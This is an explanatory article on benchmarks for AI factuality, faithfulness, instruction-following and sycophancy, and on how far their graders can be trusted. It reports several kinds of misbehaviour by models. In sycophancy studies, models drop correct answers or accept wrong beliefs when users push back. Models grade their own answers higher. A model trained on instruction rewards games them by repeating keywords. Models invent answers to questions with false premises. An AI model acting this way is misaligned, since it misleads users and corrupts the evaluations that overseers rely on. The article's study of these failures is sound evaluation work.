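SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience all favour questions that models often get wrong. Without that filter, the best models would all score close to 100%, making it impossible to distinguish between them. But a model that gets 12% of these questions wrong will probably have a much lower error rate on the questions people normally ask. FACTS Parametric starts from popular subjects, which makes its topics realistic, but then drops the questions that models usually get right.

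Filtering can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both fail 50 of the same questions. If the testers keep only the 100 that one model failed, that model scores 0% and the other scores 50%, even though both are equally accurate on the full set. Jackson and colleagues reduce this bias by filtering with models from many companies. They also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor other models in the GPT-5 family. The ranking of models only a few points apart is therefore doubtful, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 11% and 59%.

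### Leaked questions

If test questions and their answers end up in a model's training text, the model can score well by reproducing them from memory. Public benchmarks such as SimpleQA carry this risk. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. It published 10% of the original set, chosen so that models scored about the same on that sample as on the full set. It removed those questions in version 1.1 and then published a new sample.

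When version 1.1 came out, the company compared 86 models' scores on its public questions with their scores on its private ones. The average difference was 0.2 points. This shows that the public sample is representative, but it is little evidence about leaks, because the models had had almost no time to learn from the new questions. Repeating the comparison a year later would be more informative, because a model that then did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have been trained on them.

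The drawback of private questions is that outsiders cannot check them. *SimpleQA Verified* found and corrected wrong answers in SimpleQA, which was possible because the questions were public. Users have to trust Artificial Analysis to find its own mistakes in the private part of AA-Omniscience. In October 2026, the company reported that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of its Intelligence Index, so more of the ranking now depends on that trust (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

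### Memory tests in a world with web search

Many AI products can search the web, but Artificial Analysis argues that a model still needs some knowledge to search well. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), its announcement of the benchmark, the company gives the example of a question about MCP. A model that knows the subject will search for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, while one that doesn't might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

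A model also has to recognise when it doesn't know a fact and should search for it. If it is wrongly confident, it may answer straight away. For this reason Jackson and colleagues suggest that a cautious model with little knowledge could work well with search tools. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the original questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test the model with search.

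A low hallucination rate when answering from memory therefore counts in a model's favour, but the online shop should still test its assistant with the search tools switched on.

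## Benchmarks that check long answers claim by claim

A biography or a product comparison can contain dozens of statements, and a single mark for the whole answer doesn't show how many of them are false. Benchmarks of long answers therefore usually have a grader, either a person or a language model, split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that can be true or false on their own. The grader then looks for evidence about each claim, labels it supported or unsupported, and combines the labels into a score.

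Suppose the online shop's assistant replies, "You can return the headphones until 2 April, and we pay for return shipping." This reply makes two claims, and if the deadline is right but customers pay for shipping, half of them are supported. A benchmark tests factuality if it checks the claims against outside sources, and faithfulness if it checks them against a document supplied with the question.

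### FActScore's test of biographies

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model listed the claims in each biography, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers compared the claims with the English Wikipedia and labelled them supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A biography's score is

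supported claims / all claims,

and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals. Grading whole sentences would have been too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. All three have long been replaced, but two patterns in their errors matter for test design. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those at the start, so a test with only short questions can miss many of the errors in long answers.

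Irrelevant claims also lower the FActScore. About 12% of the claims in PerplexityAI's biographies were unsupported and 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85% instead of 71.5%. The FActScore therefore combines factual errors with a kind of expectation mismatch, and PerplexityAI's 71.5% does not mean that more than a quarter of its claims were false.

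PerplexityAI cited sources for 37.6% of its unsupported sentences and 36.0% of its supported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

Min and colleagues assume that every claim matters equally. If the shop's assistant makes 19 correct statements about returns and gets the deadline wrong, it scores 95%, even though the customer could lose the refund. A model can also raise its score by writing only a few safe sentences, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. In a later comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37, so readers of GPT-4's biographies got much more correct information.

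### A score that depends on how much the user wants

LongFact, a 2024 benchmark by Wei and colleagues, builds the amount of information into the score. Its grading method is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Bang and colleagues explain that SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as the grader and Google Search for evidence. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

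recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1,

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*K* is the number of supported facts the user wants. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

Suppose someone asks for a history of the Suez Canal, and the answer contains 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones. With *K* = 40, precision is 18 / 20 = 0.9 and recall is 18 / 40 = 0.45. The final score is

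2 × 0.9 × 0.45 / (0.9 + 0.45) = 0.6.

A second model writes a longer answer with 36 supported and 14 unsupported claims. Which answer scores higher depends on *K*:

| Answer | Precision | F1 if the user wants 10 facts | F1 if the user wants 40 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 supported, 2 unsupported | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 36 supported, 14 unsupported | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The score therefore depends partly on an expectation, though it looks purely factual. With *K* at 40, the longer answer scores higher even though it has seven times as many unsupported claims. That setting may suit a student collecting material to check later, but it would be a poor way to choose a medical chatbot.

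The choice of *K* also greatly affects the scores of real models. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with *K* at 64 because it wrote too few supported facts.

*FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual in long answers, sets *K* at 100. Following SAFE, it adds to every question a request for as many details and examples as possible. A high *K* is fair after such a request, but most chatbot users don't want 100 facts in an answer. A company that adopts the formula should estimate *K* from the answers its own users prefer.

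*K* also doesn't account for which facts the user needs. A history of the canal could reach full recall with 40 supported facts and still leave out who paid for it. The completeness score that IMDA recommends avoids this problem by comparing the answer with a list of the claims it should contain, but someone has to write that list for every question.

### Answers that must stick to a document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests faithfulness in long answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, 860 public and 859 private. Each task has a document, a human-written request (such as a question or a call for a summary) and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run up to 32,000. The people who wrote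 the requests avoided any that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

Model graders first decide whether the answer addresses the request. Without this check, a model could get a high score by saying almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the model replies that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The document supports this reply, but the reply is useless. Disqualifying such answers lowered the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 85.8% to 82.9% and moved it from first place to second.

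The graders then check the answer against the document and fail the answer if even one claim is unsupported. The history of the canal, with 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, would have a precision of 90% under SAFE but would fail here. Longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims would pass only 82% of the time.

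An answer can pass both checks and still be false, because models must follow the document even where it conflicts with information from their training. The answer based on the shop's faulty returns policy is an example.

At launch in December 2024, the highest score was 83.6%, by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2024).

### The FACTS suite

A year later, Google made FACTS Grounding one of four parts of a larger suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the sizes and the first results:

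| Part | Task | Questions | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Long answers based on a document | 1,719 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% |
| Multimodal | Questions about an image | 1,522 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% |
| Parametric | Short facts from memory | 2,104 | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% |
| Search | Short facts that require web searches | 1,884 | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% |

The overall FACTS score is the unweighted average of the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, although it scored five percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding. Claude 4.5 Opus answered only 30.6% of the Parametric questions correctly but 73.2% of the Search questions. For a law firm that wants summaries of contracts, the relevant score is therefore Grounding, not the average.

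The Grounding part has the same tasks but new graders and a revised prompt, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2024. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since December 2025.

The Multimodal part also grades longer answers, and it separates omissions from errors. For each image, people list the facts that an answer must include and others that it may include. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. GPT-5 covered the essential facts in 59.9% of answers and avoided contradictions in 64.7%. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3%).

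This rule can be harsh. One model's description of a mural of the alphabet included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. Few people who wanted the description would reject it for that. FActScore can be too lenient because it weights all claims equally, so a long answer with one disastrous error can still score 95%.

### Vectara's summaries

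Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard that ranks AI models on their summaries. The first version used 1,000 articles, and by the end so many models scored near the top that it was hard to tell them apart. The newer dataset has more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to medicine, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are difficult texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara keeps the articles private.

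Each model must summarise the article in no more than a fifth of its length, without drawing inferences or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means that it includes content the article doesn't support, even if that content is true.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that contain hallucinations, excluding articles it refused to summarise. Suppose a model refuses the 50 hardest of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 95 of its 950 summaries. Its rate is 10%. If it had also summarised the 50 hardest articles and hallucinated in 45 of those summaries, its rate would have been 14%. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

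When the new dataset launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and difficult articles. The models that know the most or reason best are therefore not always the most faithful. But a small model that copies sentences from the article would also do well on this test, and the leaderboard has no separate check on whether a summary includes the important points.

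### How well graders agree with people

All of these leaderboards depend on model graders because human grading is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid human graders about $4 per biography, so grading the 6,500 biographies in their later comparison by hand would have cost about $26,000.

Their first experiments with automatic grading show why a grader needs evidence. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it gave InstructGPT a score of 82% and itself 90%, while people gave them 42.5% and 58%. When ChatGPT could consult passages from Wikipedia, its scores fell to 48% for InstructGPT and 65% for itself.

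To test graders, researchers need answers in which people have already marked the errors. *RAGTruth* (2024), the best-known collection of this kind, contains nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote when given source documents. People marked the exact words that the documents did not support. The answers come from six models and three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning data into text (*LUMINA*, 2025). The labels separate content that conflicts with the documents from content that has no basis in them, and obvious cases from subtle ones.

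*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part, the share of answers with at least one marked error ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Those models are too old for the rates to matter to buyers now, but researchers still use the collection because such detailed human labels are rare. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public benchmark of its type with human labels fine enough to test a detector word by word.

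Agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a grader. When Jacovi and colleagues tried different instructions for their graders on about 400 answers with human labels, one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time. But people had accepted about 85% of the answers, and this version accepted nearly everything, including 94% of the unsupported answers. The researchers instead chose their instructions by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported answers and the F1 for unsupported ones, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

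Even with the best instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 56% of the unsupported answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and GPT-4o 32%. When told to double-check its work, GPT-4o accepted 18% of them, but it also rejected 39% of the supported answers, up from 17%.

The newer graders are not clearly better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 on 320 answers, of which people had accepted 252, or 79%. The published precision and recall imply these results:

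| Grader | Supported answers rejected | Unsupported answers accepted | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 64% |

Gemini's overall figure of 77% is close to the human one only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It graded 77 of the 320 answers incorrectly. A grader can therefore produce a roughly correct overall score while being unreliable on individual answers, which matters if a company wants to use it to block bad answers before customers see them.

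These error rates also limit how high a model can score. If the graders made mistakes at the same rates for every model, a perfectly faithful model would score 83% with Gemini as the grader and 73% with GPT-5, or 78% on average. The highest score in December 2025 was 74%, four points below that average. Some of the apparent room for improvement on the leaderboard may therefore be grader error, although the graders may make fewer mistakes on newer models' answers than they did on this small test.

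Grader errors also make models look more alike. With the same rates, a model that is faithful in 90% of its answers would score about 74%, and one that is faithful in 70% would score about 67%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about seven.

Specialised detectors have similar problems. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that trained detectors such as Vectara's HHEM perform poorly on a difficult set of human-labelled summaries. The commercial version behind Vectara's leaderboard may do better, but small differences between models on that leaderboard deserve caution. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with longer documents, and finds that leading detectors still score well below the best possible score. It also finds that an ordinary language model with simple grading instructions was competitive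 with them.

### Graders that favour their own answers

The models that grade answers on FACTS Grounding are also tested on it. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The benchmark averages scores from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models so that no company benefits from having the only grader.

The current version has only two graders, one from Google and one from OpenAI. If each still favoured its own company's models by about three percentage points, averaging their scores would give both companies an advantage of roughly 1.6 points over Anthropic and xAI. This could change the order of models with similar scores, but it would not explain the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 (69.6%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%) on Grounding in December 2025.

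Differences in strictness between graders are much larger than this bias. In the original test, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 86% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to the public tasks, and GPT-4o accepted 67% of the same answers. Scores from different graders therefore can't be compared, even on identical questions. Researchers who need results that others can repeat may prefer *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial grader at any time.

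### Unclear claims and missing evidence

People don't always agree on the labels. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 96% of claims by InstructGPT, 90% by ChatGPT and 88% by PerplexityAI. Some claims have no clear answer. PerplexityAI listed the 2018 film *Zero* among an actress's successful films, while Wikipedia called it a commercial failure. The label "unsupported" makes sense if success means ticket sales, but a critic might define success differently.

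A claim labelled "unsupported" may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found seven that they could reject only by reading a whole Wikipedia page and finding no mention of the claim. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which he may well have done without anyone adding it to Wikipedia. In three other cases the freelancers had made a mistake. In one, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did.

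A different source of evidence can change the result. When *FactAlign* replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE, the number of supported claims per answer still matched the original closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82. This may be because a claim needs only one good source to count as supported, whereas a grader that finds no evidence can't tell whether the claim is false or the source is incomplete. A third label, such as "not enough evidence", would keep these cases apart.

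### True claims that mislead together

Splitting an answer into claims removes the connections between them. Suppose a customer who has already opened the headphones asks about a refund, and the assistant replies: "Our refund period is 30 days. Many customers try their headphones before deciding. Your last day is 2 April." If each sentence is true, a grader that checks the claims one at a time would give the reply full marks, even though together they wrongly suggest that the shop accepts opened headphones.

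Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implied deception. They also give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that gets a high FActScore even though a reader can't tell from it how she became queen. It correctly includes that she was queen, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but it leaves out how she regained that place.

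The relevance check in FACTS Grounding catches only the worst cases of this kind. In the original version, an answer failed only if all three graders rejected it, and the graders often disagreed with people about which answers to reject. A stricter test would have a grader read the whole answer and write down what a reasonable customer would conclude from it, then check that conclusion as an extra claim. For the headphones, the extra claim would be "I can return them even though I've opened them", and it would fail.

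### Better graders and human checks

Using several graders reduces favouritism but doesn't remove errors that they share. In the test with 320 answers, the two graders' acceptance rates averaged 70%, which was further from the human rate of 79% than Gemini's rate alone. Both graders rejected good answers too often, which averaging can't correct.

Before grading a summary, FaithJudge gives its grader a few other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. These examples show which details models tend to get wrong in that article. According to *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, the resulting verdicts are much closer to human ones than those of trained detectors or of graders without examples. The method works well for a leaderboard that uses the same articles for years, but it is less practical for a shop whose assistant answers new questions every day, because people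 would have to label examples for each subject first.

A shop can instead have people grade a random sample and use the results to correct the automatic score. If the grader accepts a share *g* of the supported answers in the sample and a share *f* of the unsupported ones, and accepts a share *q* of all answers in the full test, the true share of supported answers is about

(*q* − *f*) / (*g* − *f*).

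For the two FACTS graders together, *g* is about 0.78 and *f* about 0.42. A model with a score of 0.74 would then really be faithful in about

(0.74 − 0.42) / (0.78 − 0.42) = 89%

of its answers. The correction has a price, because dividing by 0.36 makes any sampling error in *q* almost three times as large. Errors in *g* and *f* add to this, and the FACTS estimate of *f* comes from only 68 unsupported answers. The human sample must therefore include enough bad answers, and human mistakes matter too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that errors in the labels make detectors perform worse.

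The shop would also need a new human sample whenever it changed the assistant's model, because an automatic method's error can differ between models. In Min and colleagues' experiments, one automatic method came within half a percentage point of the human score for ChatGPT but was ten points too low for PerplexityAI.

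## Tests of whether an answer does what the user asked

An answer can pass every factual check and still not do what the user asked. FACTS Grounding disqualifies only the worst of these answers, so other benchmarks directly measure how well an answer does what the user asked. Some use a program to check whether the answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Others grade answers against experts' lists of what a good answer should contain, or have people choose the better of two answers.

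### Instructions that a program can check

An instruction such as "write fewer than 100 words" is easier to check than "write in a friendly tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains at least one instruction from 25 types that a program can verify, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a ban on commas.

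IFEval reports accuracy per prompt and per instruction. If a user asks for two paragraphs, no commas and a postscript, and the model leaves out only the postscript, it gets no credit for the prompt but gets credit for two of the three instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 84% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 77% of the prompts.

Even simple checks can go wrong. A program checking for "P.S. I do like the cake" may reject the sentence if the model puts it in bold. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, for which the program removes formatting and the first or last line before checking again, but this can accept an answer that is one line too long.

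IFEval doesn't test whether answers are true. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words for the answer. The scoring program checks only the length, so a false answer within the limit would pass.

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that the models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction rather than how to follow instructions in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

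Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding it for following checkable instructions. They compared its general answers before and after on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model grader:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for following instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for instructions and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

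The model became much better at following instructions, but its answers became less useful. In an extreme case, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required at least 972 words and several keywords. The answer was only the keywords, repeated over and over. Adding a reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost much of the improvement on IFBench.

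### Rubrics written by physicians

Most requests involve needs that no program can check. OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Language models generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for each one, as *Medmarks* (2026) explains.

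The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A model grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points earned / total of the positive points.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a clinician whose patient has haemophilia, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly. The patient is bleeding into a joint and their blood pressure is falling. An AI assistant's advice met two of the four criteria shown:

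| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is −3 / 25, or −12%, which Ravichandran and colleagues raise to zero. The advice would fail even if every statement in it were true, because it doesn't tell the clinician to get help. If it had told the clinician to call for help early, it would have scored 17 / 25, or 68%.

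HealthBench labels each criterion as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following, so testers can report accuracy separately. In the total score, however, points for clarity and completeness can offset a factual error.

*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians set the weights of its criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. The criteria themselves seem better supported. *Position* (2026) compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' real chats, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28.

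The wording of grading criteria also affects scores. Some criteria award full points if an answer does "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these into separate items and graded the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations affected. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could earn partial credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so these flaws matter more to a hospital that requires a minimum score than to one that only wants the best model. The physician who wrote a criterion may have meant "at least one" literally, in which case splitting it makes the test worse.

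Whether an answer is good can depend on the user's country. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, for example by replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. Among the criteria they changed, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts differed between the adapted version and a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same material again. The ranking of 18 models was similar under both versions, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking could miss these differences.

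### How well graders agree with physicians

OpenAI had physicians check whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

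Its macro-F1, the measure Jacovi and colleagues also used for their graders, was 0.709. In a sample *MAM-AI* (2026) used to compare graders, a grader that always answered "met" would have matched the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only about 0.46.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it contained no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it. A difference of a point or two between models on HealthBench may depend on whose judgement the grader follows.

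### Votes between two answers

Preference votes require no rubric. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A common way to turn votes into ratings is the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = rating of A − rating of B,

where *p* is the probability that a user prefers model A. If A wins three quarters of its votes against B, its rating is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

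Votes can reflect wishes users never put into words, such as a dislike of long introductions. They also work for poems and birthday messages, where no answer key exists. But a vote doesn't show why the user chose an answer, and one answer can win even if both are bad. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) rejected an existing set of paired answers as a test of instruction-following because the preferred answer did not necessarily follow the instructions.

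Voters can also reward mistakes they don't notice, such as the shop assistant's reassuring but false deadline of 30 April. Training a model on such votes teaches it to give more answers like that.

### Images that match the prompt

Testers usually judge a generated image against the prompt rather than reality, so a grey elephant is wrong if the user asked for a purple one. GenEval, a widely used benchmark, has 553 prompts about objects and their number, colour and position. An example in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) is "A blue cup on the left of a pink table". GenEval uses image-recognition models to identify the objects and fixed rules to check whether the image matches the prompt.

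GenEval is now so easy that it can't separate the best systems, and its checker makes many mistakes. *RAISE* (2026) reports a score of 0.94 out of 1. When *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 review 227 images that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 accepted 190. The review did not include images that had passed, so it gives no estimate of how many bad images GenEval accepts. *EPIC* relies mainly on a successor, GenEval 2. A high score on either benchmark would not show that a model can draw an accurate diagram of the heart, because showing that would require checking the image against anatomy as well as the prompt.

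### Agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when the users are wrong. Sharma and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to the summary of their results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), models changed correct answers when users challenged them and praised work more when users said they had written it. People also sometimes voted for agreeable answers that were no more truthful than the alternatives.

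In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, because of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that describes the withdrawal and a later training reward aimed at sycophancy.

Sycophancy rates depend on which questions testers include. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users made statements such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. But a model that doesn't know the answer may have good reason to accept a user's suggestion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counts only questions the model answers correctly even after testers swap the answer options. The rate is the share of these questions where at least one wrong opinion changes the model's answer.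 Trying more wrong opinions can only raise the rate, so results are comparable only if testers try the same number.

### What happens when developers make a model warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style affects accuracy. They rewrote models' replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm models with questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

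The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4. The difference grew when users revealed more about themselves:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
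| Question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| Question, wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A wrong belief might be "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so the extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Answer length doesn't explain them either, because the warm models' error rates were still 7 points higher on average after adjusting for it. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the increase in errors.

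The experiment shows that developers should test accuracy again after changing a model's style. It doesn't prove that every warm model must be less accurate. The training examples contained validating language as well as empathy, and a developer could try to teach a model to comfort a sad user while correcting the user's mistake.

### Users rated the more accurate assistant lower

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. The baseline had no special instructions, an "objective" prompt put accuracy first but required the model to remain respectful, and two other prompts called for mild or strong sycophancy. The model did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions in all four. They then had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions.

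Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated that version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | — |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
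| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Users were least satisfied with the version that best resisted pressure. The baseline gave almost seven times as many correct answers under pressure as the strongly sycophantic version, but users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly, so a company that relied on these ratings would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

However, the users did not knowingly prefer false answers. The policy questions had no agreed correct answer, and the accuracy figures came from other conversations. People may have disliked the objective version's manner, since they also found it less respectful. An experiment where people rate answers that researchers have also fact-checked would provide stronger evidence.

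Less agreeable feedback also didn't produce better work. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with advice from one of the four versions. The final emails' quality, as scored by a model, did not differ significantly between versions.

### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes an accurate answer has to correct a false premise in the request, as with the customer who asked about a 60-day refund period that didn't exist. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) grades such answers by giving a model grader the false premise and the correct information. An answer scores 1 if it challenges the premise and 0 if it accepts it.

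*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. It needlessly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it had room to be more cautious.

A test of whether a model challenges false premises must also include questions with sound ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 120 questions of each kind. With normal instructions, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. A test with only false premises would have shown a large improvement, but across all 240 questions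 the model was right about whether to object only about 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

When a model objects to a false premise, its correction also needs to be right. An automatic check matched the correction to the reference answer for only 47% of the false-premise questions. A useful test therefore reports how often the model objects, how often its correction is right, and how often it rejects a sound question.

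Newer models easily handle simple false premises, according to *MultiHoax* (2025), so testers need subtler ones. Test questions also need dates, because a question about when a TV season will arrive on a streaming service may have a false premise today and a true one next year. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) hides errors in routine tasks, such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion", and reports that such requests make models less likely to correct errors they can recognize. A model that writes the explanation might score well on instruction-following but mislead the user.

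### Can satisfaction stand in for accuracy?

User ratings cost little to collect, come from real requests, and can reveal problems that testers didn't expect. The case for relying on users to report wrong answers, instead of running a separate accuracy test, is strongest when users can check an answer before rating it. A programmer who asks for code to sort a list, for example, can run it and see whether the list is in order.

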